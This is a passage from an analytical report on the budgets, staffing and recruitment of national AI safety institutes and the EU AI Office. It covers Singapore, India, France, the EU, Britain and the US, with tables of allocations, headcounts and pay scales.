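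On 22 May 2024, the day after leaders endorsed the Seoul texts, Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre as its AI safety institute (NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024)).

All of the S$50 million predates the summits. The government announced it 17 months before Bletchley, and according to the Digital Trust Centre's *About Us* page, the grant started on 1 October 2022, 13 months before it. None of it is new money for an AI safety institute, so a comparison that lists it as Singapore's response to Bletchley or Seoul is wrong.

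The grant also had a wider purpose, originally covering privacy protection, trusted data sharing and digital identity, as well as training people and helping local companies. iTnews Asia's *Singapore launches centre to research digital trust technologies* described it in 2022 as part of the country's research plan, RIE2025. The minister, Josephine Teo, gave trustworthy AI as one example at the launch, so the centre did not have to change direction completely to become a safety institute.

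The institute could have received at most about S$34 million of the grant, assuming the grant runs for five years and the centre spends it evenly. Nearly 20 months had passed by the time of the designation in May 2024, so about S$16 million would already have been spent. The institute would have received the full S$34 million only if the centre had stopped all its other work, and the centre still describes itself as a national centre for trust technologies in general.

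Earlier funding can still pay for new work. According to Singapore AISI's *About Us* page, the institute drives the country's AI evaluation and testing in partnership with IMDA. IMDA pays for any work its own staff do, outside the S$50 million, so the grant may understate what Singapore spends on testing as well as overstate the institute's budget. IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* page lists joint research, shared practice and training as areas for cooperation with foreign institutes, and a small institute can do all three at low cost.

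To show what Singapore added after the Seoul summit, the centre would need to separate its spending on AI safety from that on privacy and identity, both before and after May 2024. A rise in AI safety spending would be new effort even if the grant stayed the same size, because the centre would have moved resources from other work.

Singapore's approach also reflects a view of what such an institute is for. Japan's Cabinet Office groups Singapore with Canada and South Korea, as countries whose institutes work through open-source tools and the research community. Britain and the United States instead build the ability to test models inside government. A university centre with a research grant is a reasonable starting point for the first kind of institute, but S$50 million, spread over several years and several subjects, would be a small budget for the second.

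### India: one rupee in 500

India announced its institute in January 2025 on a hub-and-spoke model, in which a small central office coordinates research at universities and other partners. The institute is part of the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (about ₹104 billion) over five years (*Public AI Compute Infrastructure of 10,000 or more GPUs to be Established*, on the prime minister's website, narendramodi.in).

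In a parliamentary reply in late 2024, a minister divided the outlay among the Mission's pillars. Elets eGov's *IndiaAI Mission* lists the amounts.

| Pillar | Allocation (₹ crore) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Finance for start-ups | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application development | 689.05 | 6.6% |
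| Datasets platform | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe and trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

The safety pillar's ₹20.46 crore is about US$2.4 million at ₹84 to the dollar, or about 0.2% of the Mission's budget. The Mission set aside five times as much for overheads and contingencies. Spread evenly over five years, the pillar's money comes to ₹4.1 crore a year. The institute may not get all of it, because the cabinet's original plan also included developing Indian tools for safe and ethical AI.

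The allocation also predates the institute. The minister's reply came before the January 2025 announcement, so unless the government has since added to the pillar, the institute must rely on money the Mission had already assigned to safety. As in Singapore, this is existing funding under a new name.

The Mission has received and spent much less than planned. The Indian government publishes a budget estimate before the year starts, a revised estimate towards the end of it and the actual spending a year later. The figures below are for the entire Mission.

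| Financial year | Budget (₹ crore) | Revised estimate (₹ crore) | Actual (₹ crore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 552 | 173 | 19.24 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000 | 800 | Not yet in the budget tables |
| 2026–27 | 1,000 | Not yet in the budget tables | Not yet in the budget tables |

In 2024–25 the IndiaAI Mission spent 3.5 per cent of its budget and 11 per cent of its revised estimate. Its total spending that year, on everything from computing to start-ups, was less than the five-year allocation for its safety pillar. The budget and revised estimate come from Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Sees Rs 2,000 Crore Allocation in Union Budget*, and the other figures from *India AI Mission* (2026), an analysis by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre.

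In February 2025, CeRAI's *Announcements on AI in the 2025-26 Union Budget* calculated that the IndiaAI Mission's new allocation of ₹2,000 crore was a 1,056 per cent increase on the previous year's revised estimate. The calculation was correct, but both figures were forecasts that turned out too high. ThePrint's *Budget 2026 allocates Rs 1,000 crore for IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reported that the government later cut the ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore, then budgeted ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27.

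If the government spends the ₹800 crore and the ₹1,000 crore in full, the Mission will have used about ₹1,819 crore in three years, 29 per cent of the ₹6,223 crore that an even split of the outlay would have given it by then. To use the whole outlay by March 2029, it would have to spend nearly ₹4,300 crore in each of the last two years, more than four times its 2026–27 budget.

Officials called the halved budget part of a deliberate strategy, while outside experts warned that India could fall behind, according to *AI plan collides with funding reality as budget halves outlay* in the trade publication TelecomLive. The officials' account has some support. The Takshashila Institution reports that the computing pillar alone had disbursed more than ₹1,100 crore in subsidies, compared with roughly ₹819 crore in the Mission's spending figures up to March 2026. The larger number probably includes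 subsidies that the Mission has granted but not yet paid, in which case the Mission is doing more than its spending figures show.

None of these totals separates out the safety pillar. If the pillar received its 0.2 per cent share of the Mission's money each year, it would get about ₹3.6 crore of its ₹20.46 crore by March 2027. Its share for 2024–25 would have been about ₹380,000, enough to employ one or two people at most. In practice money is not released that evenly. A handful of university grants can move faster than contracts for thousands of chips, and ministers could easily release the full ₹20.46 crore if they wanted to. Checking whether they did would require figures for the money released to the pillar and from the pillar to the institute.

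Under the hub-and-spoke model, a low figure is less alarming than it looks because universities already pay the researchers at the spokes. This also makes the institute's size hard to establish. A professor with a small grant from the Mission might spend one day a week on its work or four, and the rest of the salary would appear only in the university's accounts.

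## France and the European Union: existing staff and Commission posts

India's institute has a small allocation in a national programme, but France's appears to have no budget of its own, as it is an arrangement between bodies that already had budgets. The EU AI Office's staffing and funding are easier to trace because the European Commission publishes how many people it wants for a new task and where the money would come from. But reports from late July 2026 put the number of staff enforcing the rules on advanced models at between about 35 and 72, and one counted 38 recruits for whom the Commission had not yet secured a budget.

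### France: an institute made of other bodies

The French minister for AI, Clara Chappaz, announced the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025. Its four members are the national measurement and testing laboratory LNE, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science research institute Inria, and PEReN, a government unit of digital specialists (LNE, 2025). The prime minister's defence and security secretariat (SGDSN) and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate lead INESIA together, according to InDiplomacy.

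INESIA appears to have no budget, staff or legal personality of its own. This is an inference from its structure, since two existing offices lead it and four existing bodies do its work. A separate line for INESIA in any of their accounts would disprove it.

*Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), a dossier from the ministerial committee on AI (Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle), describes creating INESIA as a way to give France the "ressources nécessaires" (necessary resources) for building trust in AI. "Resources" here means the institute itself, not a sum of money. The dossier also calls INESIA a first in Europe, although Britain had founded its institute almost 15 months earlier.

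Before INESIA existed, France's LNE had worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years and had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of systems for language processing, image processing and robotics. Few of the other institutes could draw on that much testing experience when they opened. LNE's earlier work did not result from the INESIA announcement, just as Singapore's 2022 grant was not a response to the Seoul summit.

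Neither INESIA's total cost nor any increase since January 2025 is known. Calculating them would require asking each member how much staff time and computing it devotes to the institute, because ANSSI is part of the SGDSN, Inria and LNE are public bodies with their own accounts, and PEReN belongs to the central administration.

### The budgets behind INESIA

The budget of the lead body, the SGDSN, is only weak evidence of INESIA's resources. The SGDSN is funded from the part of the state budget that covers the prime minister's services. The government's budget bill for 2026 gave these services €1.06 billion in payments, 3.34 per cent more than the year before, according to Sénat's *L'essentiel sur… le projet de loi de finances pour 2026* (2025), a summary by the upper house of parliament. The bill also cut seven full-time equivalents, all from the programme that pays for the SGDSN and other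 coordinating offices, but the summary does not link the cut to INESIA.

Security work did better than the rest. A separate Sénat opinion on the same budget found that the 2026 allocation for the SGDSN's security services included the increases planned in France's strategic review of July 2025. ANSSI's director-general told the senators that earlier top-ups had paid for infrastructure programmes the agency would otherwise have postponed. This is a reason to be cautious about coordination without new money. If ANSSI needed extra funds to keep its existing programmes on schedule, testing AI models for INESIA had to compete with those programmes for money.

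The Cour des comptes, France's national audit office, has criticised the national AI strategy, of which INESIA is a small and late part. In a report on the website Vie publique, it puts state investment in the strategy's 2023–2025 phase, which aimed to spread AI through the economy, at €1.1 billion. It also finds that the government launched the phase without a prior evaluation. The criticism concerns the phase as a whole, so it is not evidence that INESIA in particular is short of money.

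Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI and digital affairs, told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, that the prime minister had decided to create a national authority for digital matters and AI. If INESIA's work moved to this authority, the institute could get a budget line and a staff list for the first time, though the move alone would not add staff.

### The AI Office: 140 staff

The Commission set up the AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). This supports the earlier of the two founding dates that sources give. The office is part of DG CONNECT, the Commission's directorate-general for digital policy. Some of its staff already worked on AI there, so its headcount has always included existing staff.

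The EU AI Office had a reported target of 140 staff. In December 2024 it had about 85, of whom about 30 were implementing the AI Act, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024) by Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament. By September 2025 it had more than 125 and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. It reached 140 before June 2026, by which time Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had given that figure in a parliamentary reply (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

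| Date | Whole office | Share of the 140 target |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | 61% |
| September 2025 | More than 125 | At least 89% |
| By June 2026 | More than 140 | Just over 100% |
| July 2026 | 145 | 104% |

The office therefore met its original target but missed the later one. Hiring 35 people and losing none would have given it about 160 staff at the end of 2025, but seven months later it had 145. The net gain of about 20 understates recruitment because some people left. At least two moved to the British institute in 2025, according to Transformer.

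Senior posts took longer to fill than junior ones. The Commission recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, but in September 2025 the office still had no head of its safety unit and no lead scientific adviser. Applications for the adviser's post had closed in December 2024. The Commission gave the job to Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported his appointment around the start of August 2026, some 19 months after the deadline.

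### Which staff work on advanced models

Most of the office's 145 staff do not supervise the most advanced models. The AI safety team has 38 people and the regulation and compliance team has 34, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). These two of the office's six teams make up about half of its staff.

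Other counts from the same days differ but mostly describe the same people. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives 71 for the two teams combined, one fewer than Soares. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 for the unit that evaluates models, presumably the safety team. Touzet, policy lead at the non-profit SaferAI, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement. That is close to the size of either team, so she was probably counting only one of them.

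In her reply, Virkkunen had given the safety unit's size as over 40. The later figure of 38 could mean that a few people left between her reply and the end of July, or that her number included unfilled posts. Both figures are below the 50 or so that CSIS expected in 2024.

### How the Commission gets a new post

The Commission cannot create a permanent post by itself. Its officials and temporary staff fill posts listed in an establishment plan, which is part of the EU's annual budget. The Commission proposes the plan, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, vote on it.

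Contract agents and seconded national experts are external staff and fall outside the plan. The Commission pays them from its general administrative budget or from the support budget of a spending programme. For the AI Office, the relevant programme is Digital Europe, which funds the development and use of AI and other technologies. A team that needs more people can therefore ask for permanent posts, find money for external staff, or redeploy existing staff from other work. Redeployment leaves the Commission's total staff unchanged.

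To staff the AI Office, the Commission proposed redeploying existing staff and requested money for external staff, but no new permanent posts. In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending the AI Act to give the AI Office two more tasks. It would supervise AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, along with AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. From 2028 it would also run a sandbox, where companies can test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. The Commission estimated that this work would need 53 full-time equivalents.

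| Source of the 53 | Officials | External staff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current staff, redeployed | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Additional staff | 0 | 38 | 38 |
| Total | 5 | 48 | 53 |

The 15 would come from within the AI Office: five officials, five contract agents with legal expertise, three more contract agents for the sandbox, and two people to run IT tools. So if the 38 arrived, the office would grow from 145 to 183, not 198. Redeploying the 15 would add nothing to the budget, but it would take about a tenth of the current staff away from other tasks. The Commission acknowledged in the same document that the current staff were "fully allocated" to implementing the AI Act.

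The proposal would add 38 people, although it could be misread as adding 48 or 53. One footnote describes all 48 external staff as additional, but the staffing table assigns ten of them to current staff. The safety team also had 38 people in July 2026, but that number is unrelated to the request.

Not all of these people would be a net gain for public supervision in Europe. The Commission pointed out that national authorities would no longer have to oversee the systems supervised from Brussels, so member states could use their own staff elsewhere.

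### New staff paid for with old money

The Commission's plan for the 53 came with a budget of €11.9 million over two years.

| Source of money | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's administrative budget | €0.97 million | €0.97 million |
| Digital Europe, staff and support costs | €2.64 million | €6.28 million |
| Digital Europe, AI projects | €0.50 million | €0.50 million |
| Total | €4.11 million | €7.75 million |

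Almost none of this would add to EU spending. The administrative money covers the five officials the Commission already employs, and the Commission had already set aside the €0.5 million a year for the AI Office in Digital Europe's work programme. The 38 staff would be new to the office, but the EU would pay for them by spending less on other things. The Commission planned to take their 2026 costs from the programme's existing support budget and their 2027 costs from the programme's AI budget, which also pays for AI development and deployment.

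Based on the table, each external employee costs about €101,000 a year and each official about €188,000. The 38 additional people would therefore cost about €3.8 million a year, which is small compared with the fines the office can impose.

Transformer, citing the Center for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, reports that the office started with €46.5 million. It doesn't say what period the sum covers, so a yearly figure can't be calculated. At the same staff cost rates, €46.5 million spent only on staff would pay for a constant 145 people for between 20 months and just over three years, depending on the mix of officials and external staff.

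The Commission can also add capacity by appointing independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, which the AI Act allows. Contracts for that work would increase spending without changing the headcount. The €0.5 million a year in the plan would not buy much of this testing, although the office can draw on other parts of Digital Europe.

### Did the 38 arrive?

Soares reported on 30 July 2026 that the 38 additional posts for the office were a proposal and depended on the EU's 2027 budget. A day later, AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) prematurely reported that the EU was expanding the office with "an additional 38 people who will begin monitoring AI companies". According to Politis, the Commission had advertised contract positions and expected about 40 to become available during 2027.

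The money for 2026 covered 48 external staff for six months, so the Commission had hoped to have them at work by the middle of that year. Even if it filled every position on 1 January 2027, they would start half a year late.

The final version of the Omnibus postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products to August 2028, which gives the office time to recruit before it has to enforce them. But transparency duties for chatbots and AI-generated content began to apply on 2 August 2026, and the office enforces them for the systems it supervises.

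### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to investigate providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can perform many different tasks) and to fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and request access to it. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), only the Commission's AI Office can enforce these rules, so no national authority can take over if the office is overstretched.

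The office used its powers within a month. On 29 August it sent two sets of formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one set, it asked developers about safety, security, outside evaluations and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, though Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

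The other set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, which is nearly one company for each of the 34 people in the regulation and compliance team. Each request must include its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and a warning about fines, and staff must then read the replies. If a reply is inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself, which takes far more technical work than reading documents.

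Companies and outside bodies take on some of the AI Office's work. Many leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that gives them a common way to demonstrate compliance, which probably saves the office time. Meta has not signed it, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter, so officials will have to assess more of their practices case by case. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, helps with cyber risks. New complaint and whistleblower channels also provide information, but officials have to sort through it.

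### Are there enough people?

Virkkunen was replying to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules after the disclosures about Anthropic's Mythos model. She cited the headcount and ENISA's support, and said that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. She also said that information requests and access to models would become mandatory in August.

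Her answer, that the AI Office's legal powers make up for its small team, has some merit. The office can require access to a company's model, whereas the British institute needs the company's consent to test one. But access is of limited use without people who can test the model.

The Commission's budget papers describe current staff levels as "only sufficient for the current scope of supervision". This means that in November 2025 the Commission thought it had enough people to supervise models, but not enough to supervise AI systems too. It was asking for money at the time, so it had a reason to stress any shortage, yet it did not claim one for its work on models.

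In 2024 Voss called for more than 200 staff to implement the AI Act during 2025. The two enforcement teams had 72 in July 2026, 36 per cent of his figure. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, and the two teams have 45 per cent of that number. If all 38 additional staff joined them, they would have 110, or 69 per cent of Pour Demain's figure. In Sweden, Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* puts the likely need at over 150.

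These estimates cluster between 150 and 200, but they don't all count the same work, and agreement among people who want stronger enforcement is weak evidence that the number is right. Counting the tasks the office has to do would settle the question. An office that mainly checks companies' own safety reports could probably manage with far fewer than 160 people, while one that repeats the companies' most important tests for each major release might need more.

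Funding is only part of the difficulty. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and funds Transformer's publisher, told Transformer that the slow pace of hiring was concerning and that applicants take other jobs while they wait. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, said that salaries that look good by European standards cannot compete for AI specialists. If he is right, posts created by a larger budget would at first go unfilled.

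Touzet advises the office to work with the staff it has by concentrating on the few providers with the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks. She expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, disagrees in part. She told Dagens PS that the Commission should resist putting all its enforcement resources into cybersecurity and loss of control, because it should not choose which risks to investigate based on headlines.

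## Pay, contracts and secondments: how institutes recruit technical staff

Even a funded institute needs permission to create each post and a salary that candidates will accept, and many jobs require the new hire to have a security clearance. AI companies compete for the same researchers and engineers, and can usually hire them sooner and pay them more. The British government pays its institute's technical staff well above the normal civil service rate. Other governments rely more on people who come for a few years from universities, companies or other public bodies.

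### Why money does not become staff at once

After a post is approved and advertised, the institute tests and interviews candidates. The chosen candidate usually has to give notice to an employer and may also have to wait for a visa or a clearance. The salary stays unspent in the budget until the new hire starts.

NIST's 2027 request allows an average of three months for hiring. Leading AI researchers normally go from application to first day in one week, according to *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) by the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring in Britain.

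The delay matters more when people stay for short periods, because each post then falls vacant more often. In the long run:

share of time a post is vacant = time to fill it ÷ (time to fill it + length of stay)

If a post takes three months to fill and people stay two years on average, it is empty 11 per cent of the time. An institute with 100 posts would then have about 11 vacancies at any moment, and would underspend its pay budget every year even if nobody had cut it. It would have about six vacancies if people stayed four years, or one if they stayed two years but it could hire in a week.

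### What the British institute pays

Britain's AI Security Institute advertises five pay levels for technical staff, each made up of a base salary and a "technical allowance". The allowance is ordinary taxable pay that staff can spend freely, but the institute makes pension contributions only on the base salary. The figures below come from its February 2025 job adverts and its *Expression of Interest*, a general advert for technical roles that was online in August 2026.

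| Level | Total pay, both dates | Base, February 2025 | Base, August 2026 | Allowance, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

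The allowance makes up 39 to 50 per cent of total pay. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary, so the whole rise on promotion from 6 to 7 comes from the allowance. The institute sets this pay outside the government's standard framework for digital and technology specialists, on the grounds that the work needs deep expertise in frontier AI.

Total pay did not change in those 18 months, because the institute raised the base by 8 to 12 per cent and cut the allowance by the same amount in pounds. Staff gained only through their pensions. The employer contributes 28.97 per cent of the base, so the higher base added £1,200 to £1,700 a year in contributions, depending on the level. If prices rose by 3 per cent a year, a salary frozen for 18 months lost about 4 per cent of its value.

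These are high salaries for the British public sector. In June 2026 The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a two-year post at £45,505 to £51,465 that required candidates to be eligible for the strictest level of security vetting. The safety institute's lowest technical salary is 26 per cent above the top of that range, although the two jobs may differ in seniority.

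The institute was still trying to solve the problem in July 2026, when it advertised for someone to work on pay and retention in a labour market that it said "looks very different from most of the Civil Service". According to the AI Security Institute's *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, the work covers the technical allowance, "non-standard" forms of reward and individual senior pay cases, and is a top priority for the director and the chief technology officer. The institute gave no figure for the gap with private employers. The post paid £44,620, between the base salaries for Levels 3 and 4, but carried no technical allowance. A Level 3 engineer would therefore earn at least £20,000 more, including the allowance.

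Some people take the job for reasons other than pay. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times story from May 2026 in the Indian Express, describes Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American who leads the team that tries to break models' safeguards. He joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. The institute can offer him access to unreleased models from several companies, whereas company researchers mostly work on their employer's models. It also offers freedom to publish and no product deadlines. These advantages cost the institute little, but they probably matter less to a mid-career engineer with a mortgage than to a recent graduate.

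### Hiring without open competition

British civil servants normally get their jobs through fair and open competition. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Civil Service Commission make exceptions where the needs of the civil service justify them. Appointments made under these exceptions are for a fixed period.

In 2024 the institute argued to the Commission that it had to set up quickly and needed skills that did not exist elsewhere in government. They agreed to pilot "Class Approvals", which let the institute appoint a small number of people without a full competition if the roles and selection process met agreed conditions, including several technical and behavioural interviews. After the institute had reported regularly on its use of the scheme, the Commission raised DSIT's allowance for exceptions and has since offered the arrangement to other organisations.

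The Civil Service Commission presents this as a success, but it designed the scheme and so has an interest in doing so. It does not give the size of the allowance or how long appointments took before and after the scheme began. One of its safeguards is to publish every exception at Pay Band 2 (director grade) and above. Most of the researchers hired this way would be well below that grade, so the list shows little about how much of the technical team is on temporary terms.

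The process still takes more than a week. According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page as of November 2026, a technical candidate submits a CV and a short statement, takes one or two skills assessments and then has two to four interviews, including a conversation with the leadership. The institute may adapt the process somewhat to the role and the candidate, according to the same page.

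In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team and asked the next government to keep empowering it to recruit, according to Research Professional News. DSIT recruits outside specialists through an Expert Exchange Programme and a new team for finding AI talent. In 2025–26 it still listed a lack of digital skills among its ten principal risks.

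### Vetting and nationality

The British institute can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas. Non-technical staff must meet the normal civil service nationality rules, and the July 2026 pay post offered no sponsorship.

Vetting requirements reduce this openness. The Counter Terrorism Check and the more thorough Security Clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK. Developed Vetting, which gives access to the most sensitive material, usually requires ten years. Not every post needs a clearance, but an October 2025 advert for a research scientist, reproduced in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, required Security Clearance and a willingness to undergo Developed Vetting.

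A researcher who moves from California can get a visa and a job, but not a job that requires Security Clearance. On a two-year contract, they would meet the minimum residence requirement for clearance at about the time the contract ended. An institute that recruits abroad for short stays has to keep enough long-term residents for its classified work, or divide the work so that uncleared staff can do most of it.

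### American pay limits and temporary appointments

US law caps most federal salaries. The limit for the main pay scale was $195,200 in 2025, close to the £145,000 that the British institute pays at Level 7. That is about $193,000 at the exchange rate in the New York Times story, which puts £360 million at about $480 million. The British figure is not a strict limit, because the institute gives £65,000 to £145,000 as the range for most offers.

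NIST's 2027 request includes $5.1 million in pay and benefits for 25 full-time equivalents, or about $204,000 each, so it does not plan to pay everyone the maximum. If benefits add a third to salary, the average salary would be about $153,000, or £115,000, which is the top of the British Level 5. The American institute therefore appears to offer similar pay to the British one, although private technology salaries are higher in the United States.

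Federal agencies have several ways to hire faster, but fewer ways to exceed the pay limit. Direct-hire authority lets an agency skip the usual ranking of applicants when qualified candidates are scarce, but it does not raise the salary. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university can lend a researcher for up to two years, with a possible extension to four. The researcher remains a university employee, and the university and the agency agree how to share the cost. This lets a professor work for the institute without giving up a permanent post, but it does not help recruit engineers from companies.

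At the July 2026 House hearing, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued for recruiting people on this kind of temporary basis. According to FedScoop, he wanted an organisation that could get talented people "to come for tours of duty" and test models. He did not say how long a tour should last or what it should pay, but he told the committee that it "does require resources". Recruits would give up a few years of higher pay rather than a career in industry, but the federal layoffs and hiring freeze may have made even a short spell in government look risky.

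Senators Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on 26 February 2026. According to MeriTalk, it would expand federal authority to hire technical AI experts, require oversight and audits of temporary fellows, and direct the development of high-priority occupations in AI. The Senate Commerce Committee approved an earlier version by voice vote in 2024, but that version did not become law. Wider hiring authority would help most if slow recruitment were leaving the institute with unspent money, and much less under a stopgap budget that gives it no money for new posts.

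### Contract agents in Brussels and borrowed staff in Japan

The Commission wants to fill all 38 additional posts for the EU AI Office with external staff, mainly contract agents. Contract agents work for it on limited contracts, and EU staff rules generally stop them from spending more than six years in the Commission's departments in that role. Rules that apply across the EU institutions also set their pay grades, so the AI Office cannot add an allowance for AI specialists as the British institute does. EU staff pay an EU tax in place of national income tax, so their salaries are worth more than they appear from the gross figures. Even so, the office has lost applicants and staff to other employers.

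Japan's institute takes staff on secondment from ministries. A secondee already has a government salary and has usually passed the government's background checks, so a ministry can send one within months. But ministries employ few people who can test an advanced model. Of the 13 secondees that officials asked for in 2026, only the three on AI security and defence came close to technical work. To build a testing team, the institute still has to compete with other employers for engineers.

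Companies lend staff too. The insurer Sompo Japan, for example, lends the institute its director. Sompo uses AI but does not develop the most advanced models, so the potential conflict of interest is smaller than it would be with a director from an AI company.

| Route | Usual employer during the stay | Usual length | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| British appointment by exception | The British government | A fixed period | The institute has to find another route to keep the person |
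| US loan from a university | The university | Up to two years, extendable to four | Not open to staff of AI companies |
| Commission contract agent | The Commission | Up to six years | Pay grades set for all EU institutions |
| Japanese ministry secondee | The home ministry | One to two years | Few ministry staff have the technical skills |

### How long people stay

The British institute's website gives the size of the technical team but not the number of people who have left, so it doesn't show how many were hired. The team grew from about 30 to about 100 in two years, which would have taken about 70 hires if nobody left, or about 100 if a quarter of the team left each year.

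In June 2026 the AI Security Institute's *About* page named five leaders: an interim director, a chief technology officer, a chief scientist, a research director and a chair. By late November three had left those posts. A permanent director had replaced Adam Beaumont, the interim director. Jade Leung had stepped back as chief technology officer at the end of September, and the institute was describing Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist. In October the institute was also inviting expressions of interest in a research director's post, which could mean a fourth change or an additional director.

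Three changes out of five in under six months is a lot, but the figure overstates the loss. An interim director is supposed to be temporary. Leung gave up her full-time roles for personal reasons but stayed on as vice-chair, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Nitarshan Rajkumar, a founding member of the institute, left the civil service altogether in August 2024 after two years as a policy adviser, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024).

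Job adverts give a rough idea of vacancies, since one advert can cover several hires and an institute does not advertise posts it cannot afford. On 12 October 2026 the institute listed eight openings, but four were expressions of interest, which collect names for possible future posts. The other four equal about 4 per cent of a technical team of 100, which is a low rate. In November, about a month after the Treasury announced the additional £120 million, the careers page showed no open technical roles. The page may have lagged behind the job board, but there was no sign yet of a hiring round to match the money.

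The evidence on why people leave is mostly anecdotal. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several of the British institute's staff had gone on sick leave because of stress (summarised in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*, 2026). The sources blamed an intense schedule of testing unreleased models and worry about how quickly the technology was advancing. One former employee thought that believing you are working on the world's most important problem can produce a stressful and sometimes toxic culture. "Several" doesn't show how common the problem is, and people with complaints are more likely to talk to reporters. But if the account is right, higher pay alone would not keep these people, and hiring more colleagues to share the testing might help more.

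Kommersant's summary also reports that many researchers are resigning over moral fatigue and doubts about safety, but that claim covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as the institute. It cannot show that government testers leave faster than company staff.

There is little firm evidence on moves from institutes to AI companies. The best-documented moves are into institutes. Leung had led the governance team at OpenAI, and Irving and the research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Institutes publicise these hires but have no reason to announce that an engineer has left for a company, so the public record probably understates departures to companies.

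### The case for and against short stays

Supporters of short stays argue that knowledge of advanced AI goes out of date quickly. Someone who left an AI company last year is more likely than someone who left five years ago to know how its newest models work and which tests its staff run. Fixed terms also make it easier to recruit people who would refuse a permanent government career. People who return to industry may take an understanding of government testing with them, which could make companies more willing to cooperate.

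The main objection to short stays is that staff take knowledge with them when they leave. Some of it can be preserved in tools such as Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, which keeps working after its developers leave and which outsiders can help maintain. Much else is harder to write down, such as how a company's previous model behaved, which results turned out to be errors, and whom to call when a test shows something alarming just before a release. Short stays therefore suit research projects and building tools better than managing relationships with companies, which would have to be rebuilt every two years as staff changed.

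Conflicts of interest are the other objection. A tester who is on loan from an AI company, or who expects to apply for a job at one, has a reason to be lenient with it. Shares in a former employer create the same problem but are easier to detect. The risk is greater in an institute that depends on companies' goodwill for access, because its managers may also want to avoid a quarrel.

To address these conflicts, DSIT checks the investments of outside recruits, as it did with the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth. A US criminal statute bars federal employees and university staff on loan to the government from working on matters in which they have a financial interest. British civil servants may need approval for a new outside job, depending on their seniority, and the government can impose conditions for up to two years after they leave. The audits in the Future of AI Innovation Act would add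 a check specifically on temporary fellows.

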